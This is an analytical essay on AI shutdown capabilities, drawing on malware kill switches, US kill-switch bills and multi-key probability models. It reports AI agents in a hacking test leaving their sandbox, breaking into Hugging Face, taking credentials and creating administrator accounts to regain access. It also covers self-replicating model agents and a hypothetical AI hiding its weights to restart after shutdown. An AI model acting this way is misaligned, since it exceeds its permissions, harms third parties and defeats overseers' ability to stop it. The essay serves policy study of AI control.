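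The owners of these computers hadn't agreed to any of it. When the FBI stopped Coreflood, Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody could know for sure what a command would do on other people's machines, and that it might break an important one. The US government shared some of that caution in 2011, when it planned to uninstall Coreflood only for victims who consented in writing. It later removed Qakbot and PlugX from computers without asking their owners. Internet providers were to tell the owners of machines with PlugX afterwards.

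The authorities still have a good defence for acting without owners' consent. Asking hundreds of thousands of strangers would give thieves months of extra time, and testing a command first, as the FBI did with PlugX, reduces the risk of side effects. Above all, hardly any owner wants malware on their computer. That argument is much weaker for an order to shut down an AI service, because customers want the service.

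### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI needed no court order to stop its own agents in July 2026, but it took more than three weeks to do so after the first clear warning. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it uses for customers, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. An internal research model accounted for most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

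On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed an internal service that supplied them with software. Investigators found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service, so OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weak points. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw.

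The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their exercises. They broke into parts of its live systems between July 11 and July 13 and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own servers and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

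After another alert on July 19, OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21 and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test (OpenAI, 2026).

Stopping the models took longer than stopping the test. By July 23, staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was off. On July 28, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the model mainly responsible. On July 29, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A different internal model had already used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access.

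Throughout those weeks, OpenAI had the authority and the means to stop the test. Hugging Face had the strongest reason to want it stopped, but didn't know whose agents they were. In its later technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. A government official with the power to order a shutdown would have helped only if they knew more or had better judgment than the staff on call.

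OpenAI also decided how much to tell the public, and when. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives put heavy pressure on the company to explain what had gone wrong. OpenAI brought in outside reviewers, but the details first came out in stages, through updates to a blog post.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives. The text published by Lieu's office has a drafting date of July 13, so its main provisions were probably written before the attack became public.

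The bill would apply to a company that operates a covered AI system, or a product containing one, and offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company, counting its affiliates, must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A covered system is one whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices.

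These companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, and would have to consider milder measures too, such as slowing the system or disabling one of its abilities. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The bill counts four kinds of event:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
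- behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Events during "red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave in a controlled setting, or during other structured testing don't count.

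Once an incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the department's cyber security agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto the order. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, warn affected users where it could, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance independently, through an audit, system data, an inspection or other forensic work. There is a good argument for this check, because OpenAI discovered another version six days after staff had reported that everything was off.

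A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary did not answer in that time, the petition would count as refused. A petition would not suspend the order, so a company that petitioned at the last moment could be shut down for a week before it got an answer. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for an order.

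Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so a $20 million fine would equal roughly two weeks' revenue for each day of defiance. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine would be about 15% of a day's revenue, which might be cheaper than shutting down. The Attorney General could still ask a court to make such a company comply.

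### Whom the bill leaves out

The revenue threshold excludes start-ups, even those with very capable models. The computing threshold may also exclude more models over time. If cloud prices halve, a developer could train a model with twice as much computing as before without reaching the $100 million limit. Homeland Security could correct for this because it would update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

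The department could not remove the exemption for companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A developer that only publishes weights for download may also fall outside the bill, because a download isn't clearly a hosted service or anything similar. Including such developers wouldn't achieve much, since they can't stop copies on other people's machines. The bill also doesn't give the department an emergency power over a cloud company that only rents out the chips, though that company might be the only one able to stop a stolen or escaped model.

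*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June, but the bill's text does not fit either event very well.

The Hugging Face attack grew out of structured testing, which the bill excludes. Homeland Security could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they were breaking into another company. That seems the more sensible reading, but a company could dispute it while the attack continued. OpenAI also hadn't sold the model mainly responsible or offered it to anyone. The company might qualify because of its other products, but the bill doesn't settle whether a company's public services bring its unreleased models under the same rules.

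In the June case, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department acted because of the models' advanced hacking abilities and had to "awkwardly use an export law". Under the bill, the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, and having a dangerous ability isn't one of the four kinds of incident. The government might therefore still have to use export controls if it faced the same models again.

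Export controls are a crude way to order a shutdown. They regulate who may receive a technology, so an order about foreigners ended up cutting off Anthropic's American customers as well. The main export control law, passed in 2018, also exempts most of the department's decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so the House bill's right of appeal would be an improvement for an AI company.

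### Competing proposals in the Senate

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a shutdown switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and would let the developer, not the government, decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) describes this as the latest of several failed attempts to move AI legislation through Congress.

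Paul thought the requirement was too open-ended. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He suggested that a bipartisan committee study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. The House bill's thresholds partly address Paul's objection because a small medical software company wouldn't meet them, but a hospital that relied on a large company's model could still lose access to it in a shutdown.

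Leaving the decision with companies protects them from a hostile government, but a company loses money when it stops a popular product, so it may wait too long. It may also misjudge the danger. On June 27, OpenAI's staff let the test run even though stopping it would not have reduced sales.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a broader draft that a group of senators was working on. The draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, placed a legal duty on AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a duty of care), and overridden state AI laws. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, blocking the release may be the only order that works, but officials would have to act on predictions, before the model had caused any harm.

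Those talks had stalled by September 29, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In August, Lieu had argued that the House bill needed to pass this year because AI agents were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again. When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Roll Call (2026) noted that the lack of a federal framework left AI subject to state laws and general statutes.

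### Clear authority and its dangers

Supporters of the House bill think it would be reckless to work out the government's powers in the middle of an emergency. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares a shutdown capability to brakes, which let people drive faster because they can stop. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring such a capability, which is a less divisive question than whether the government should be able to order its use.

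Clear rules could also restrain officials. The June controls show that the government can already take a model away from everyone without a law written for the purpose. The House bill would add a list of reasons for which an order may be issued, a requirement that the response be proportionate, a report to Congress on each order, and a way to challenge orders in court. Someone who distrusts the government might prefer these rules to leaving it to act without them.

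Critics worry that an extortionist or a hostile state could use the switch to stop a model for all its customers, either by breaking into it or by forging an order. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who sent urgent requests while posing as police, Bloomberg reported the following year. The House bill requires companies to build the capability but doesn't tell them how to protect it or how to verify an order. Homeland Security should cover both in its rules.

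An official could also abuse legal authority to order a shutdown. Large AI systems often do things their developers didn't intend, and the bill defines a loss of control broadly enough to cover much of this behavior. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company might therefore find a qualifying incident easily. A court could enforce the proportionality requirement, but it might not rule for months, and by then customers would have moved to a competitor.

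Harm to people who rely on a service is the hardest to avoid, because even an honest and correct shutdown order causes it. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the general rules. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat that requirement, so in a crisis the interests of a hospital that relied on the service would depend on what the Secretary thought proportionate. The company would have to warn users only "to the extent practicable".

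### How many people should have to agree

Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes abuse harder, but it also makes a necessary shutdown less likely to happen. Suppose three people in separate organisations each hold a key. Each person can be reached in an emergency with probability 0.9, and an attacker has compromised each key with probability 0.01. All these chances are independent, and everyone who is reached agrees to a necessary shutdown. These numbers are illustrative.

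If one key is enough, a needed stop fails only when all three holders are unreachable, and a false stop is possible when at least one key is compromised:

missed stop = 0.1³ = 0.001

false stop possible = 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

If the switch needs two keys, a stop fails when no holder or only one is reachable. An attacker needs at least two compromised keys:

missed stop = 0.1³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.028

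false stop possible = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With three keys, everyone has to be reachable, and the attacker has to compromise them all.

| Keys needed | A needed stop fails | A false stop is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Going from one key to two makes false stops about 100 times less likely but missed stops 28 times as common. A third key reduces false stops further, but they were already rare, and with three keys more than a quarter of needed stops fail.

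The better choice depends on how much harm each mistake does and how often a real emergency occurs. This example assumes a 10% chance of needing a stop in a given year, that the 0.01 covers the same year, and that attackers use every opportunity. Requiring two keys instead of one then adds 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.0027 missed stops a year and prevents about 0.0294 false ones. One key is better only if a missed stop does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false one. That could easily be true of an agent attacking a power grid, but probably not of one sending spam. Three keys are better than two only if a false stop does more than 80 times as much harm as a missed one.

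If all three holders use the same login system, and there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker controls it, the risk of a false stop under the two-key rule rises from 0.03% to about 0.13%. Under the three-key rule, it rises about a thousandfold, to 0.1%. Requiring the third key then gives hardly any extra protection.

The calculation also assumes that the holders recognise an emergency. OpenAI's on-call staff were reachable on June 27 and decided the test could continue. If each reachable holder sees the need to stop only half the time, the chance that a given holder turns the key falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A needed stop then fails 17% of the time if it requires one key, 57% if it requires two and 91% if it requires three. In practice the holders would probably see the same reports and make the same mistake, so adding people wouldn't necessarily improve the decision.

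Better staffing reduces missed stops with fewer drawbacks than changing the number of keys. If a duty rota made each key holder reachable 99% of the time, and holders judged correctly when reached, missed stops under the two-key rule would fall from 2.8% to 0.03%, the same rate as false stops under that rule.

The number of keys required could also depend on how long the stop lasts. One holder might be able to pause a system for a day, but extending the pause would require a second holder. A thief with one key could then cause at most a day's outage, provided that the same key couldn't start another pause when the first ended. In a real emergency, the other holders would have a day to read the evidence and agree to extend the pause.

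The House bill is closest to a one-key system for government orders, because the Secretary only has to consult the other two officials. The company can't lawfully refuse to carry out the order. Congress could limit abuse without slowing orders down by making each one lapse after seven days unless a judge extended it. Seven days is about as long as the bill allows for a petition and an answer. A wrongful order would then end without the company having to win a case, but a dangerous system could be turned back on if the judge wasn't convinced in time.

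## How much the malware record can say about AI risk

The table below compares eight malicious programs, some of which nobody could stop. Each delay starts at the malware's first known use, so it includes the years before anyone tried to intervene.

| Malware | Did its creators intend the switch? | Who triggered it | Delay | What stopped | What remained or came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Disputed, probably not | A researcher, by accident | 6 to 7 hours | New copies that reached the address | Encrypted files; edited copies spread for years |
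| Stuxnet (2009 version) | Yes | Its creators, in advance | 3 years | Further spread | Installed copies, some until at least 2014 |
| Flame | Yes | Its operators | Unknown, but within days of its exposure | Copies that contacted the operators' servers | Copies that contacted servers the operators had lost |
| Coreflood | Yes, for their own use | US government | About 10 years | Copies in the US, until the next restart | The program itself |
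| Emotet | No, police used its update system | Police, led by Germany | About 7 years | Copies that received the police file | Other malware; Emotet returned within a year |
| Qakbot | No, the FBI sent its own uninstaller | FBI | 15 years | Copies that fetched the uninstaller | Other malware; Qakbot returned within four months |
| PlugX | Yes, for their own use | French authorities and the FBI | At least 10 years | Copies on computers that were online | Copies on USB sticks |
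| NotPetya | It had none | Nobody | n/a | Nothing, though each copy ran only until a restart | Wrecked computers |

### Why the table gives no success rate

Counting the switches that worked doesn't give a success rate, because the count depends on what "worked" means. Stuxnet's expiry date succeeded if the aim was to prevent new copies, but none of the eight cases succeeded if the aim was to halt every existing copy.

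The cases are also far from a random sample. WannaCry is famous partly because a researcher stopped it for $10.69, and NotPetya because it did so much damage and nobody could call it back. Coreflood and PlugX are in the table because governments sent them commands. The table includes no malware with a switch that nobody found or used.

Choosing cases by damage would create a different bias. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses Johansmeyer's list of 17 major worms. To qualify, a worm had to hit a significant number of companies and have a public damage estimate above $800 million. A worm whose kill switch stopped it in the first hour would probably have done too little damage to be included. Halstead and Righetti left out even Stuxnet because they doubted it had reached the threshold.

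The malware record includes only programs that somebody detected. Duqu removed itself after about a month unless its operators extended that period. If a spying program did this reliably enough, investigators might never find it, so the record may omit the most effective cases of self-removal.

The infection counts are also unreliable. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya infected about 670,000 machines, combining one source's figure of 500,000 for Ukraine with ESET's estimate that Ukraine had 75% of the total. Microsoft counted fewer than 20,000. Microsoft's count is surely too low, but the two figures differ by a factor of more than 30, so there is little hope of measuring what share of copies a kill switch would have reached.

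### What a few cases can rule out

Even a random sample of this size would settle very little. If an outcome has a true frequency of *p*, the chance that *n* random cases all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common upper limit for *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For four cases, the limit is 53%. So even if someone drew four malware switches at random and found that none had halted every copy, about half of all such switches could still halt every copy.

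| Random cases, none showing the outcome | How common the outcome could still be |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 299 | 1% |

The eight programs in the table provide less evidence than eight independent cases would, because some of them are related. WannaCry and NotPetya used the same leaked exploit six weeks apart, and Emotet installed Qakbot on some of the computers it infected.

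Collecting more cases would help only with questions about malware. None of the eight programs recognized and worked around an attempt to stop it, because none was capable of doing so. Another 299 programs with the same limitation would provide no evidence about an AI agent that can plan and edit its own code.

### Malware in published AI risk models

Halstead and Righetti, of the research centre GovAI, built a detailed AI risk model around WannaCry and NotPetya. They ask how much more damage worms would do if AI helped many more people write "elite exploits", which are attacks that work against widely used software and give the attacker a high degree of control without the victim clicking on anything. The model combines estimates of how many attackers could release such a worm, how many would want to, and how much damage it would do. The malware record is fairly useful for estimating how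 many would want to, because lone hackers released many worms before 2005, when doing so was easier.

In the model, expected damage rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year if AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write such exploits. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with a strong forecasting record, but at most 21 people answered in each round. Halstead and Righetti describe all their figures as rough guides to the order of magnitude.

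The model has no separate term for an off-switch, but Halstead and Righetti estimate what WannaCry might have done without one. They start with 230,000 infections and $2 billion in damage after seven hours, and assume that infections double about every 1.2 hours and that no computer has the patch. The damage reaches $6 billion after two more hours. After 13 more hours, the worm has reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers and done $3.9 trillion in damage.

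Halstead and Righetti don't believe the higher figures, because defenders would have patched machines or taken them offline, and the worm would have slowed as it ran out of new targets. A company that has already shut down because a tenth of its computers are infected also loses less from each further infection. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of either worm would cost about $100 billion. Their estimate of the kill switch's value therefore depends mostly on how quickly people would have responded without it, which nobody can observe.

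They also limit the model to worms that can't decide to change their own code after release, so it covers people using AI to write worms but not an AI agent that spreads itself. *Modelling Large Scale Cyber Attacks from Advanced AI Systems* comes closer to the second case. It uses state-backed hacking campaigns as case studies for attacks by AI systems and estimates that such a campaign takes at least 10,000 hours of human work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists Stuxnet as a historical analogue for one of its risks, but notes that modern AI was probably not involved.

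### A shutdown in five steps

The malware cases are more useful as a checklist of what can go wrong. Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a method called an event tree, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes. The tree starts with an accident and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. The analysts then estimate a probability for each branch. An AI shutdown would need at least five things to go right:

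1. Somebody detects the problem in time.
2. Somebody with the power to stop the system gives the order.
3. The order reaches every copy.
4. The copies obey.
5. None of them starts again.

The chance of a complete shutdown is the product of the five probabilities, where each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(shutdown) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1–2) × P(4, given 1–3) × P(5, given 1–4)

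If a shutdown requires five steps, and each has a 0.9 chance of working once the earlier ones have, the whole shutdown works with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and fails about two times in five. For the shutdown to work 95% of the time, each step would need to be about 99% reliable. The shutdown can never be more reliable than its weakest step, so improving a step that already works well does little if another one usually fails.

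The malware record can't supply these probabilities, but it has an example of each kind of failure:

| Step | Malware case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Stuxnet | The 2009 version spread for about a year before anyone reported it |
| Order | PlugX | A company took over its address in 2023, but authorities began removing it only in 2024 |
| Reach | NotPetya | No order could reach the copies |
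| Obedience | WannaCry | Edited copies ignored the signal |
| No restart | Emotet | Other malware installed a new version |

For NotPetya, the probability at the third step was zero, so the product was zero regardless of the other steps. The same is true of an open-weight model if "shutdown" means stopping every copy.

The third step also gets harder with time if the program copies itself. Suppose an order has a 99% chance of reaching each copy, independently of the others. Its chance of reaching all of them is 37% for 100 copies but only about 0.004% for 1,000. These odds may worsen while people are still arguing about the second step. With that many copies, a more realistic goal might be to stop enough of them that defenders can deal with the rest.

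*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response slightly differently, with a separate step for verifying that the incident is real. It also distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising it. If the authorities contain a system by cutting off part of the internet, then reconnect that part while copies survive, the system is no longer contained. In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI hides its weights in pieces across people's home devices and leaves behind a simple program that reads the news and restarts the AI once the emergency measures end. No known system has done this, but Emotet's return through TrickBot was a cruder version of the same problem.

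Some safeguards don't depend on someone detecting a danger and giving an order, so they need a different tree. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards prevent an action without detecting any danger. Duqu's time limit was of the latter kind, since it needed neither detection nor an order.

### Steps that share a cause

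Estimating the five probabilities separately and multiplying them as if they were independent would be a mistake. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems such as those that look for people on railway tracks, warns that models often leave out such dependence between causes of failure.

In the Coreflood operation, the government's substitute servers both sent the stop command and counted the infected machines. A computer that couldn't connect to them neither received the command nor appeared in the count. WannaCry's sinkhole also served both purposes. An AI company might similarly use one internal network to monitor its agents, alert its staff and deliver the order to stop. An agent that gained control of that network could interfere with all three.

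A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 90% of incidents are ordinary faults, in which each of the five steps works 98% of the time. In the other 10%, an agent has taken over the company's systems and each step works only 18% of the time. Averaged over all incidents, each step works 90% of the time, just as before:

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.9

But the chance that all five work is now

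0.9 × 0.98⁵ + 0.1 × 0.18⁵ ≈ 0.81

This is much better than 0.59, because if the first step has worked, the incident is probably an ordinary fault and the later steps will probably work too. A shared cause makes two backup switches more likely to fail together, but here every step has to work, so it helps if the failures all happen in the same few incidents.

The few incidents in which the agent has taken over the company's systems may matter most. In those incidents, the chance of a complete shutdown is 0.18⁵, or about 0.02%. A company could stop four out of five incidents overall and still have almost no chance of stopping a hostile agent. A risk model should therefore estimate the chance of shutdown separately for incidents with and without a takeover before averaging them.

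Shared causes can also make a shutdown less likely than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests. If people tend to notice an agent only after it has spread widely, an agent that has been detected probably already has many copies to reach. Stuxnet partly fits this pattern, because its spread beyond the target gave more people a chance to find it.

### Persistence and catastrophe

People who doubt that anyone could unplug a dangerous AI often point out that malware survives for years after defenders learn how to stop it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, makes a similar case without relying on malware. It says that an AI running in many places would have no central switch, and that turning it off might do enormous damage if power grids or banks depended on it.

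The malware record is good evidence against the claim that people can always stop a program once they know it is dangerous. One counterexample is enough to disprove that claim, and edited copies of WannaCry were still spreading in late 2018. The evidence doesn't need to come from a random sample, because the question is whether this can happen, not how often it does.

A program can persist without causing a catastrophe. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) argues that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems need not be catastrophic. It compares this to computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, and almost irreversibly, without making the internet collapse. The surviving WannaCry copies that Sophos studied couldn't encrypt files.

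The malware record is evidence against treating every escaped AI as the end of the world, but it is less reassuring about a capable one. An old worm usually becomes less dangerous because it keeps trying the same attack while defenders patch more of its targets. The Toronto laboratory's worm could read about a newly published weakness and work out how to use it, and Guan and colleagues found that it exploited three that were published after the model's training had ended. A surviving copy could therefore remain dangerous for longer.

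### A switch that the developer wants

Most malware authors did not want anyone to stop their programs. To remove Emotet, police had to take over a system that criminals had built for another purpose. AI developers can design a shutdown switch in advance, test it and keep the model on their own servers, so the malware record probably makes shutdown look harder than it is for a hosted model.

A developer can shut down a model that runs on its own servers, but not the copies that other people run after the weights are stolen or published. A criminal who builds a worm around a downloaded model has the same reasons as any other malware author to leave out a kill switch. The comparison with malware is therefore closest for a model released to attack other people's computers, and weakest for an ordinary chatbot on its developer's servers.

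### Large models and scarce chips

The strongest practical objection to the comparison is that AI models are too big to spread like worms. Stuxnet needed five megabytes of free space on a USB stick. In Air, Volkov and colleagues' *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the largest model tested as a self-copying agent has weights of about 119 gigabytes, roughly 24,000 times as much, and it ran on two expensive GPUs. Few servers open to the internet have suitable chips. Defenders can also look for huge file transfers and sudden GPU use.

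Smaller models weaken this objection. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a server, copy their own model onto it and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open-weight model that runs on one GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, they launched the model once and it copied itself, without further help, from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

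Air and colleagues made each target easy to break into and gave the agent its address. An agent in the real world would first have to find a vulnerable server with the right chips, which they think is probably the main obstacle. O'Reilly, an outside expert, told Futurism that malware has copied itself for decades, but that he knew of no case outside a laboratory where it had done so with a language model running on the captured machines.

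The trend in success rates matters more than any single rate, though some of the evidence for it is thin. An older Qwen model made no working copies in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size made 4 in 31. Zero in 25 is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%, so luck could explain much of that improvement. The improvement in Anthropic's models is too large to be luck. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. The Claude models were copying Qwen's weights, not their own, so these results show growing skill at the task but don't show that a Claude model could escape.

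Stolen computing power weakens the objection further. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't have to pass those checks or pay for the server. Copies of the Toronto worm could also share one captured GPU machine, so not every infected computer needed a powerful chip.

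The supply of suitable machines would probably still limit such a worm more than the speed of copying would. In experiments by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, and they cite a median of ten days for a company to notice an intrusion. Copies that doubled every hour would double 240 times in ten days, far more than the world's supply of chips allows, so the worm would run out of suitable machines long before then.

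### Simple programs and adaptable ones

Worms were also much simpler than AI agents, which made them easier to stop. One test on Hutchins's computer showed how new, unedited copies of WannaCry would respond to the registered address, but no single test could show how AI agents would respond to a stop text.

An agent's complexity also gives defenders more to attack. The agent needs a model, a harness, chips and often passwords, and losing any one of them may stop it. But agents can do the same job in different ways. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, copies of the agent used several methods to transfer the weights and set up their software differently on each machine. A defender who learned how to find and stop one copy would still have to check whether the same approach worked on the next.
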